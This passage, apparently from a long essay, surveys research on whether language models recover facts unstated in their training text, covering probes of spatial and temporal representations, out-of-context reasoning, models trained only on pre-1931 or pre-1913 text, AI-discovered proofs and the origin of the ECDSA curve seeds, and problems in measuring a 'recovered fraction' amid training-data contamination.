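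The resulting layout did not show compass directions. Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that these data could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or a map from its mirror image. As with the twenty towns, the experimenter gives the probe the missing directions. Even methods without a trained probe need some help from the experimenter. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) rank texts along a line between a few examples from opposite ends of a scale, and the choice of examples sets the direction.

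Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why the layouts appear. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. Static embeddings approximately reproduce the scores

Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

as dot products between the words' vectors. The score is positive if two words occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often.

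Take the four seasons, and let the score be 0.8 for a season's name with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. "Winter" and "summer" then occur together about two-thirds as often as chance. After subtracting what all four words have in common, the vectors that reproduce these scores are:

- winter (0.77, 0, 0.22)
- spring (0, 0.77, −0.22)
- summer (−0.77, 0, 0.22)
- autumn (0, −0.77, −0.22)

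The first two numbers place the seasons in order around a circle, and the third adds a small ripple. Karkada and colleagues prove that something like this happens whenever the score of two words depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. Each coordinate of the vectors is then a wave along the calendar, and the slowest waves are the largest. Months form a circle, while historical years form a curved line with ripples because they don't repeat. For the 48 adjoining US states, they computed the pattern that distance alone would produce, and it broadly matched the patterns in word vectors and in a large language model.

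A linear probe can add up such waves to approximate a straight scale of years or degrees, and more waves give a finer scale. This may explain why probes fail on unseen continents, since a sum of waves that follows a straight line across Africa and Eurasia need not follow it over the Americas. If so, the vectors could still have a layout, even though a linear formula does not extend beyond the places used to fit it.

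In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues took counts of how often words appear near each other in English Wikipedia, deleted the counts for every pair of month names, and computed new word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words had preserved the order, since "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

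They explain this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i is most common at a time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump-shaped function that peaks at zero. Averaging over the year gives each pair of words i and j a score that depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. Because many words carry the same information, deleting a few of the counts has little effect.

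Their proofs cover only static embeddings. A language model can also use context, for instance to decide whether "May" is a month or a verb. When the prompt made the meaning clear, the model's representations of the months moved closer to a circle from layer to layer.

### Only words, or the world through words

If the map comes from word associations, one could argue that the model has learned only about words. Williams (2025) gives a version of this argument in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. Structural matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between some asteroids, but this would explain nothing about the frog. Likewise, a model's activations might match the world only because they match word statistics, which themselves happen to match the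 world. If the model's success depends on the match with word statistics, the match with the world is a side effect.

The opposite view is that text carries information about the world through exactly these statistics. The statistics of month names match the calendar because seasons affect what people do and therefore what they write, and t in Karkada and colleagues' model is a hidden cause in the same sense as the hidden state of a source that prints letters. A model trained only on text can receive information about the world only through patterns of tokens. The objection that it only learned word statistics would therefore apply to everything such a model could learn, including a perfect map. The contacts that ESM-2 predicts also come from correlations between letters, and nobody dismisses them for that reason.

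This reply seems right about where the information comes from. It also implies that word statistics can reveal the geography of invented places as well as real ones. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

Word associations mix distance with many other things, so the reply does not settle what the model has learned. In a worldwide list of places, British spelling predicts longitude well, because most places that English-language writers describe in British spelling lie east of America. But it does not help to tell Perth from Brighton. A model that has learned only this mixture will be right only where neighbours share a language and institutions. A model could also learn from word statistics to separate location from the rest. It would then have recovered the layout, and could work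 out how far apart two places are even if nobody had ever mentioned them together.

The static vectors resemble the mixture. Llama-2 makes much smaller errors and captures geography within countries, which suggests that it has gone some way beyond the static vectors, but a richer set of associations might produce the same improvement. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, researchers could trace the network's map exactly to the statistics needed for prediction because they had designed the artificial grid world.

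### Tests that could separate them

Barenholtz proposes probing with items whose location or date conflicts with their names and usual associations. The Falkland Islands, for example, have British spelling and institutions but lie at about the longitude of Buenos Aires. A probe that relies on associations should place them too close to Britain. One such case proves little, since people also write about the Falklands and Argentina together, but a few hundred would show whether the errors tend to follow those associations.

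The associations of country names do not always match the facts. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Williams suggests moving the activations closer to the true pairs of country and capital, or closer to the pairs that occur together most often, and seeing which change helps the model more.

The meaning of "helps" depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and almost nobody had written about it yet. A model trained only to predict text should still answer "Warsaw", because that is what people write. A model also trained on human ratings of whether its answers are true would be wrong to say "Warsaw". Williams therefore argues that researchers should score the first model by how probable its answers are and the second by how accurate they are.

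Interventions show that models use something that varies with place and time. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron of Llama-2 at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted in sentences about when a song, film or book was written. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, which country a city is in, and altered the model's activations for the city. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points when they moved the activations towards the position that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates, but fell almost to zero when they moved them away.

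The damage is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large shift in almost any direction that matters could take the activations outside the range the network can handle. In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier they had trained on the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, though not enough to change its answer. Even this result does not show whether the model has a map or only associations, because moving the activations towards South American coordinates may also move them towards South American vocabulary. As Williams notes, the experiment had no comparison with word statistics.

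Scenes described in the prompt avoid this problem, since no training text determines whether a particular box is to the left of a particular ball. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers shifted activations along directions such as "right" or "above", and the model's answers about an object's position changed to match, though "in front of" was harder to control. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that removing a model's most important spatial features cut its accuracy on orientation tasks by 29 per cent, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. These models evidently use a layout given in the prompt, but this does not show that they recovered the layout of the real world from their training text.

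The effect of an intervention can also depend on the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that pushing a model towards treating statements as factual had opposite effects on its answers about chakras, depending on whether the questions came alone or after a long conversation on the subject. A direction that acts like longitude when the prompt is only a city's name may have a different effect when the name appears partway through a travel plan.

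Davis's question about distances suggests a test that is easier to interpret. Suppose a probe places a city 800 km too far east. If the model calculates distances from the position that the probe reads, its answers should be too short for cities to the east and too long for cities to the west. Changing the activations so that the probe reads a position 800 km further west should correct both errors. A model that only recalls distances from its training text would make errors unrelated to the probe's. The test needs pairs of cities whose distance is not given in the training text, and these are hard to identify for a large model.

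## Answers that no training document contained

Outsiders rarely know which distances a large model's training text leaves out. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a name and *fine-tuning* a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of their own texts. They then know everything those texts state about the new name. Researchers have also trained models only on old text and asked them about later events. AI systems have now also answered questions whose answers nobody knew.

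A model may give an answer that no training document contained because training put the answer into its weights, in which case it can respond at once. Or it may work the answer out when asked, by writing intermediate steps or running programs. Claims that prediction recovers hidden structure are about the weights, but many of the most impressive answers are worked out when the model is used.

### A city known only by its distances

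In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between well-known cities and an unnamed one, identified only as "City 50337". A model could then answer that City 50337 was Paris, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. It could also use this to answer further questions about the city.

As with the twenty towns, two distances can leave two possible places, and a third usually decides between them. For example, a place 5,840 km from New York and 9,710 km from Tokyo could be Paris or a spot in the Pacific west of Central America. This time there is no uncertainty about which way is north, because the model had already learned where New York and Tokyo are. The city can therefore be deduced from the new distances and what the model had learned earlier, and the model made that deduction during training.

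The model may not have needed a map for this. Ordinary text gives many distances from Paris, so a small change to the weights that makes the model treat City 50337 like Paris improves all the predictions at once. Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) that in many such experiments, fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed list of numbers to the activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept. A stricter test would put City 50337 at an unnamed point in the Sahara and ask for its distance to a city that the fine-tuning texts never mentioned, so that the model could not rely on a stored list of distances.

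In some of Treutlein and colleagues' other tasks, the models had no existing concept as specific as Paris to draw on. Models fine-tuned on single coin flips could still state whether the coin was biased, and models fine-tuned on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. But models did this unreliably, particularly when they were smaller or the structure was complicated.

### Facts that stay apart

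Models fail at much simpler deductions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same weakness on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

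The training objective explains why this result differs from the Paris one. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps the model predict every new distance, but learning to name Hawthorne when given *Abyssal Melodies* doesn't help it predict any of the text if the composer always comes first. Training text usually states famous facts in both orders, which hides the problem.

Models' difficulty in reversing facts largely disappears when the facts are in the prompt. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models reversed facts in their prompt more reliably than facts from fine-tuning. They also had a model write out reversals and other consequences of the fine-tuning texts. The fine-tuned models improved when the researchers added these to the training data, which then stated what the models would otherwise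 have had to deduce.

Combining two separately learned facts is also hard for models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) fine-tuned models on invented pairs of facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from different documents, the models could give the spouse's birthplace only when they wrote out the intermediate step. They did better without that step when one of the facts was a real one from their original training.

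A transformer can fail to combine two facts it has learned, partly because its layers run in a fixed order. To answer immediately, it must find the first fact early enough for later layers to look up the second. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) copied activations from a later layer back to an earlier one, which corrected many wrong answers. In those cases, the weights held both facts, but the network had found the first too late to use it.

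Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions this way, compared with about 10 per cent for GPT-4. It answered 34 per cent of the three-step questions, and every model tested was at or near chance with four steps. It is very unlikely that any training document links Tesla's age to radon, so these answers are deductions. However, the facts they combine are well known and appear in many forms in the training text, unlike the invented facts in the earlier experiments.

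### Models that have read only old text

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 does not reliably remove what it knows about later years (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The largest such model in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing.

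The twin did better on average. Removing knowledge questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on that kind of question. Bad scans probably explain some of the remaining gap. In a controlled experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

To test how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues measured how accurately it predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. They used bits per byte, the average prediction loss for each byte of text, which is roughly one letter. The loss rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

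Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. They compared several models trained on old text, including TypewriterLM, which they trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The table gives their results for the version of each model from before any conversational training, where they list one.

| Model | Text ends | Weights (billions) | Bits per byte, events before the cutoff | Bits per byte, events after it |
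|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.671 | 2.254 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.22 | 1.650 | 1.960 |

TypewriterLM's average surprise is 0.369 bits per byte higher for descriptions of later events than for descriptions of earlier ones. Over 60 letters this adds up to 22 bits, so the model gives a typical description of a later event about a four-millionth of the probability it gives an equally long description of an earlier one. A modern Llama model's scores stayed roughly level across the centuries, which suggests that descriptions of later events are not simply harder to predict.

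These scores are better at showing that a cutoff works than at measuring foresight. A description of a later event can be surprising because nobody could have expected the event, or only because it contains a name that did not exist yet. The scores also depend on which sources the model was trained on. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books selected as written before 1840 and measured its surprise, relative to a modern model's, at chronicles compiled much later. Its surprise climbed gradually from the late eighteenth century instead of jumping at 1840, and the court records that make up much of its later training text end in 1820. In smaller models, adding later court records reduced the rise after the cutoff from 33 to 16 per cent.

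### Later facts that slip in

Old-text models are useful for this purpose only if later facts are kept out of their training text, which has proved difficult. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to library catalogues. A catalogue may date a periodical by the year it began, so a volume from decades later can be mistaken for older text. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was a congressional journal that dates back to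 1789.

Liu's first attempt went wrong in a similar way. A program dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, and it matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection, but another audit found at least four books apparently written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the finished model had revealed this material.

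Asking a model about later events isn't a sensitive test for leaks either. Luo and colleagues found that at most 0.1 per cent of its answers about events after the cutoff gave both the right year and correct further details. But the best version of TypewriterLM managed this for only 6.2 per cent of the events *before* its cutoff, so it could have read about many later events without being able to recall them. (Talkie managed 34.5 per cent after its training in conversation.)

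That training can bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model from Anthropic, to judge talkie's replies, and an earlier version of talkie ended up writing in numbered lists like those on today's websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only replies built from the words of a source document from before 1914, plus a few function words.

### Writing Python without having seen a computer

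No text from before 1931 contains a program in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller models trained on old text a few example programs in the prompt, then asked for new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern text, though they improved slowly with more training compute.

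All of their correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one character, a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but random small edits would also sometimes produce this change, and the model had 100 attempts, with tests to identify any that worked. How often its first attempt is right would be a fairer measure of what the model has learned.

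The experiment tests whether skills learned from old text carry over to a new kind of sequence, and so far they carry over a little. It does not show that old text contains anything about programming, because the Python came from the prompt.

### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, on its own. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected that a test only an Einstein could pass defines superintelligence instead.

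Attempts so far have mostly failed. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a small model also known as Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the results. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers imitated the style of old physics books without explaining anything.

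Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because the physicist Max Planck had already introduced packets of energy in 1900. The model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the version behind the physics models, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. Another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900 and introduces a stricter version. Hla also used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens those that score well. If whoever sets the scores knows how the physics turned out, the model learns some of that from the scores.

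The failures are no easier to interpret. Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, which is often considered the decisive idea behind general relativity, and the model still made no progress. It seems to be weak in general rather than missing only one insight. It has 3.29 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but they estimate that even this would be enough only for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

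### Whether a language model can make the leap

Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that bigger models would not help. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. *Deduction* works out what follows from a rule, *induction* infers a rule from many cases, and *abduction* proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but he thinks it could not come up with those assumptions.

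Zahavy's main reason is that Einstein had almost no data to learn from. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy believes that Einstein got further by imagining what it would feel like to fall freely or to stand in an accelerating lift. A language model has no such physical experience, so he suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

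The lack of data is a good argument against one route, improving predictions of measurements. But Zahavy grants that an AI system searching the literature could find contradictions such as the one between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the theory of electromagnetism. Einstein's search started from that conflict, which is visible in text.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies from people who doubt that the leap requires a body. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from quantum field theory. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Feynman already knew which equations he had to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1911. Farmer argues that some leaps consist of recognising that two known structures are the same, as with the mass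 that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on, and that a diagram can be enough for this.

Balani and Panda add the case of Planck, who introduced packets of energy without imagining any bodily sensation. They say he did so because classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy. In the usual historical account, Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements and then looked for a theory behind it, so data played a larger part than they allow. Balani and Panda still think that language models lack a physical consequence of being wrong that would force them to give up a rule. In support, they cite results in which models' answers became far less accurate on harder tasks, while the spread of their output probabilities barely changed. This shows that the models detect their own errors poorly, but not that they could never do it well, and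 errors do have consequences for a system that tests its ideas and trains on the outcome.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests part of the dispute by giving models incomplete structures and asking them to fill in the missing part. In the simplest case, one arrow leads from a single starting point into a hidden set, and another leads from the set to a single end point. The obvious answer is that the hidden set also has one element. The researchers then add the conditions that the set has at most three elements and that some operation on it moves at least one element, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the element that the first arrow points to in place. The only solution is a set of three elements in which the operation fixes that element and swaps the other two.

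Three of the best models gave an obvious answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra conditions, and found the right answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. Across all fourteen models, only one of 13,300 attempts gave the excluded answer. Models can therefore drop a default answer when the problem rules it out. But the solution can be deduced, because the problem states all the conditions and the form of the answer. Zahavy already grants that models can deduce. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein also had to find the conditions himself.

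The 1911 test has a similar weakness. In 1907 Einstein published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model that had read everything up to 1911 would start with the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, but much of the remaining work was a search for the right equations. A cutoff before 1907 would better test whether a model can reach Zahavy's idea on its own. *GPT-1905*, which is related to GPT-1900 and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, has a suitable cutoff but is just as small.

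### New theorems

Large modern models cannot take such a test because they have read about relativity, but they can work on problems that nobody has solved. AI systems did so on a large scale in 2026, and in November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

A LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. Counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many candidates, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

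These results refute the idea that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have written. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel objects to claims of novelty because it is often hard to prove that an idea was missing from a model's training text. But mathematicians would have noticed a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the literature, though individual steps may well have come from there. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress and said that the system had introduced small new abstractions, though it still built on ideas already in the literature.

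A theorem can be deduced from axioms that many textbooks state, and it would be true in any world. A proof therefore shows how much a system can deduce from what it has read, but not whether it has learned facts about the world that its training text leaves out, such as the locations of unmentioned towns.

A new proof also does not show what was in the weights before the work began. The weights may supply definitions, known theorems and good guesses about which step to try next, while the system finds the proof itself during a long computation, by trying ideas and discarding most of them. To find out how much the weights contribute, researchers could compare a model's immediate answers with its answers after long reasoning and its answers when it can also run programs. The two-step questions are a small-scale version of this comparison.

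The skill in choosing steps does not come from text alone either. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, and its attempts were judged by a *proof checker*, a program that verifies every step. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, but a system can collect many millions of verdicts. Like the results of AlphaZero's chess games, the verdicts add nothing beyond what the rules determine, but no author wrote them down, and a real network learns a great deal from them. Rewards based on laboratory results or human ratings can also carry facts about the world. The success of such a system is therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction could achieve by itself.

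People also choose the problems. NewsNowGR quotes Georgios Evangelopoulos on OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He wrote that AI can find the needle once somebody else has built the haystack and pointed to it. This is close to Zahavy's argument, but it concerns who sets the goals, and AI could still be very good at reaching goals that people set.

### Where the seeds came from

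One result from 2026 did recover a fact about the past. Many secure internet connections rely on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. A US standard from 2000 includes curves generated from published "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create weak curves that it could secretly break. An NSA employee remembered the seeds coming from a joke phrase, so people spent years trying phrases. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found the source in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that used the computer's clock as its starting value. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

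The seeds had been in public documents, but they looked random to anyone who did not know the generator and the starting value. The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Each seed has 160 bits. If the clock reading has 32 bits, one generator can produce at most 2³² different seeds, so a wrong guess about the generator would match a given seed with a probability of about 1 in 2¹²⁸. According to the only testimony about their origin, the seeds came from a phrase, so a model that had only learned what people wrote about them would have repeated that mistake.

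This shows that a fact can be missing from every document and still be recoverable from them. The clock reading could be recovered because a different reading would have produced different seeds. But nothing suggests that training had stored the answer in the model's weights. The model calculated it after someone asked, using knowledge of how programmers of the time generated random numbers.

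## Why the fraction cannot be read off a large model

The elliptic-curve seeds and the unnamed city that turned out to be Paris are single cases. They do not show how much of a large model's knowledge it recovered and how much it took straight from its training text. The number that people want is easy to write down:

recovered fraction = (learned content that no training text states) / (all learned content).

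The numerator covers deducible and inferable content. The trouble is that nobody has agreed on a unit for either part.

The meaning of "learned" is also unclear. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that a probe of a model's activations scored 84 per cent on rare facts, while the model's own answers scored 54 per cent. The facts that the probe got right and the model got wrong belong in the denominator only if a fact counts as learned when the model cannot express it.

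### One map, three fractions

Suppose a model trains on the text about 20 towns, which states 60 of the 190 distances, and then gives all 190 correctly. Suppose also that the 60 distances determine the layout, and that the towns are known in advance to lie on flat ground.

The fraction depends on which questions are counted. The text did not state 130 of the 190 answers, so by this count the model recovered 68 per cent. But the same map also shows which of any two distances is longer. There are 17,955 pairs of distances (190 × 189 / 2), and the text compares none of them. Adding these questions raises the unstated answers to 18,085 of 18,145, or more than 99 per cent, although the model has learned nothing more.

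If we count information, the recovered fraction is zero, because the other 130 distances add no bits for someone who knows the 60 stated ones and has unlimited computing power. Even the stated distances overlap in information. If 37 well-chosen ones fix the layout except for possible flips, the other 23 add only the information needed to rule out those flips. Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity does count what calculation adds, but it measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure came from an atlas or from scattered remarks.

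Another way to count is to remove a stated distance from the text, train the model again and ask it for that distance. If the stated distances are redundant enough, the layout stays unique without any one of them, and the new model still answers correctly. The recovered fraction is then 100 per cent, because no answer depends on its distance being in the text. This result depends on how many distances one removes at once. Removing 24 leaves only 36, one fewer than it takes to hold the layout rigid, and the model can no longer work out every distance.

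The same model has therefore recovered 68 per cent, none or all of its knowledge, depending on what is counted. Each count is reasonable for some purpose. A user with a problem that nobody has written about cares about answers the training text does not state, while a publisher who wants to know whether a model needed the publisher's atlas cares about the effect of deleting it. A claim that a model recovered "most" of its knowledge means little without a stated unit.

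### Searching the training text

Developers of leading models mostly keep their training text secret, and *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) notes that this usually makes it impossible to measure what a model had already seen.

Some developers publish their training text, but its size makes it hard to search for the same content in different wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open models, reports a scan of all their training data for short runs of text that also occur in test questions. It acknowledges that this scan misses paraphrased or translated questions.

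*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such paraphrases in the published data of Olmo 3, another open model. The researchers ranked passages by how close their meaning was to each test question, then had a language model judge the best matches. They found at least one reworded duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. They ran these duplicates through the filters that developers normally use, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

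These counts are too low because the search covered only 1 per cent of the text from the first stage of training, plus the data from later stages, and the judge missed 30 per cent of one type of CodeForces duplicate. But the definition of a duplicate covers more than what the text states. A passage qualifies if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test problem, even if its problem is more general. By that standard, a page on how to calculate distances from coordinates would come close to stating every distance between towns whose coordinates are known.

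Training on duplicates of some questions can also improve a model's accuracy on questions that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by as much on the other half, but hardly changed on a related test. Counting by answers would include the second half as recovered by the model, though it may have learned only how questions of this type work.

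Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a fact was in the training text because it is on the web. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports an investigation of gaps in the model's knowledge, which found that more than 60 per cent of the relevant pages were missing from the final training text. The developers had left some of these pages out when choosing sources, and their filters had discarded the others.

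### Sorting answers into stated and unstated

Several teams have nevertheless sorted questions by whether a text contains the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this for nanochat, a small model with public training text. Among questions whose answers appear in the text, accuracy was more than twice as high for very frequent answers as for rare ones. This shows that repetition matters, but a frequently repeated fact probably also has more indirect evidence in the text.

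*CLADE* (2026) looked at facts about which diseases drugs treat or are otherwise connected with. A fact counted as unstated if the drug's Wikipedia article did not name the disease. A small language model had to pick the true disease from five options, and on unstated facts it was right 25.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance rate, so

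k = (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) ≈ 6.4 per cent.

This is one of the few published numbers that resemble part of the fraction, but we can't treat it as the share of unstated facts that the model recovered. Wikipedia's article on a drug is a tiny part of such a model's training text, and the fact may appear outright elsewhere in that text. The formula also assumes that a model has either learned a fact or answers at random. A model that has learned only that drugs with similar names treat similar diseases would beat chance without having learned any particular fact.

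Ye and colleagues came closest to attempting this directly. They sorted questions into four groups, according to whether the training text of the open model OLMo 2 covered the content and whether the model answered correctly. On factual multiple-choice questions, the largest version, with 32 billion weights, answered 80 to 83 per cent correctly when the training text covered the content and about 44 per cent when it did not.

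The unseen questions were about events after the model's release in March 2025. Most such facts, like the result of an election, cannot be inferred from earlier text. A distance that follows from 60 others would never enter the set, so the test largely leaves out the content that belongs in the numerator. To exclude anything the models might already have learned, Ye and colleagues also first asked each model every question 11 times without answer options, and dropped any question that any of three models got right even once. They acknowledge that this biases the set towards questions the models get wrong.

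Even if every question were sorted correctly, the counts in the four boxes would not give the fraction. The share of correct answers that fall in the unseen box depends on how many seen and unseen questions the researchers chose to write. To turn the counts into a fraction of everything the model has learned, they would have to draw questions at random from a list of all of it, and no such list exists.

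### Facts with more than one source

Ye and colleagues label the box for seen content and correct answers "memorisation", but a model can often infer a fact that its text also states. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. No text mentions her native language, yet a model should assume that it is French. If one page did mention it, the model would give the same answer, and either the page or the inference would have been enough to produce it.

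There may be no right way to divide the credit here. The model still gives the answer if one deletes only the page about Mary's native language, which suggests that it inferred the answer, but also if one deletes only the biography, which suggests that it copied it. One could give each source half the credit, but that would be a convention, not a finding about the model. The problem affects a large part of what people write about, because well-known facts tend to have many consequences that also appear in print. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) raises it for experiments that count how often a fact appears in a model's training text, since passages that do not state the fact may still help the model learn or guess it.

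Some inferences are little more than stereotypes. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the training passages behind a model's answers. Given a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, their model correctly completed it with "Addis Ababa". The highest-ranked passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may just have learned that people with Ethiopian names often die in the Ethiopian capital. Its answer is inferable content that happens to be right, but few people would call it a recovered fact about Shumye.

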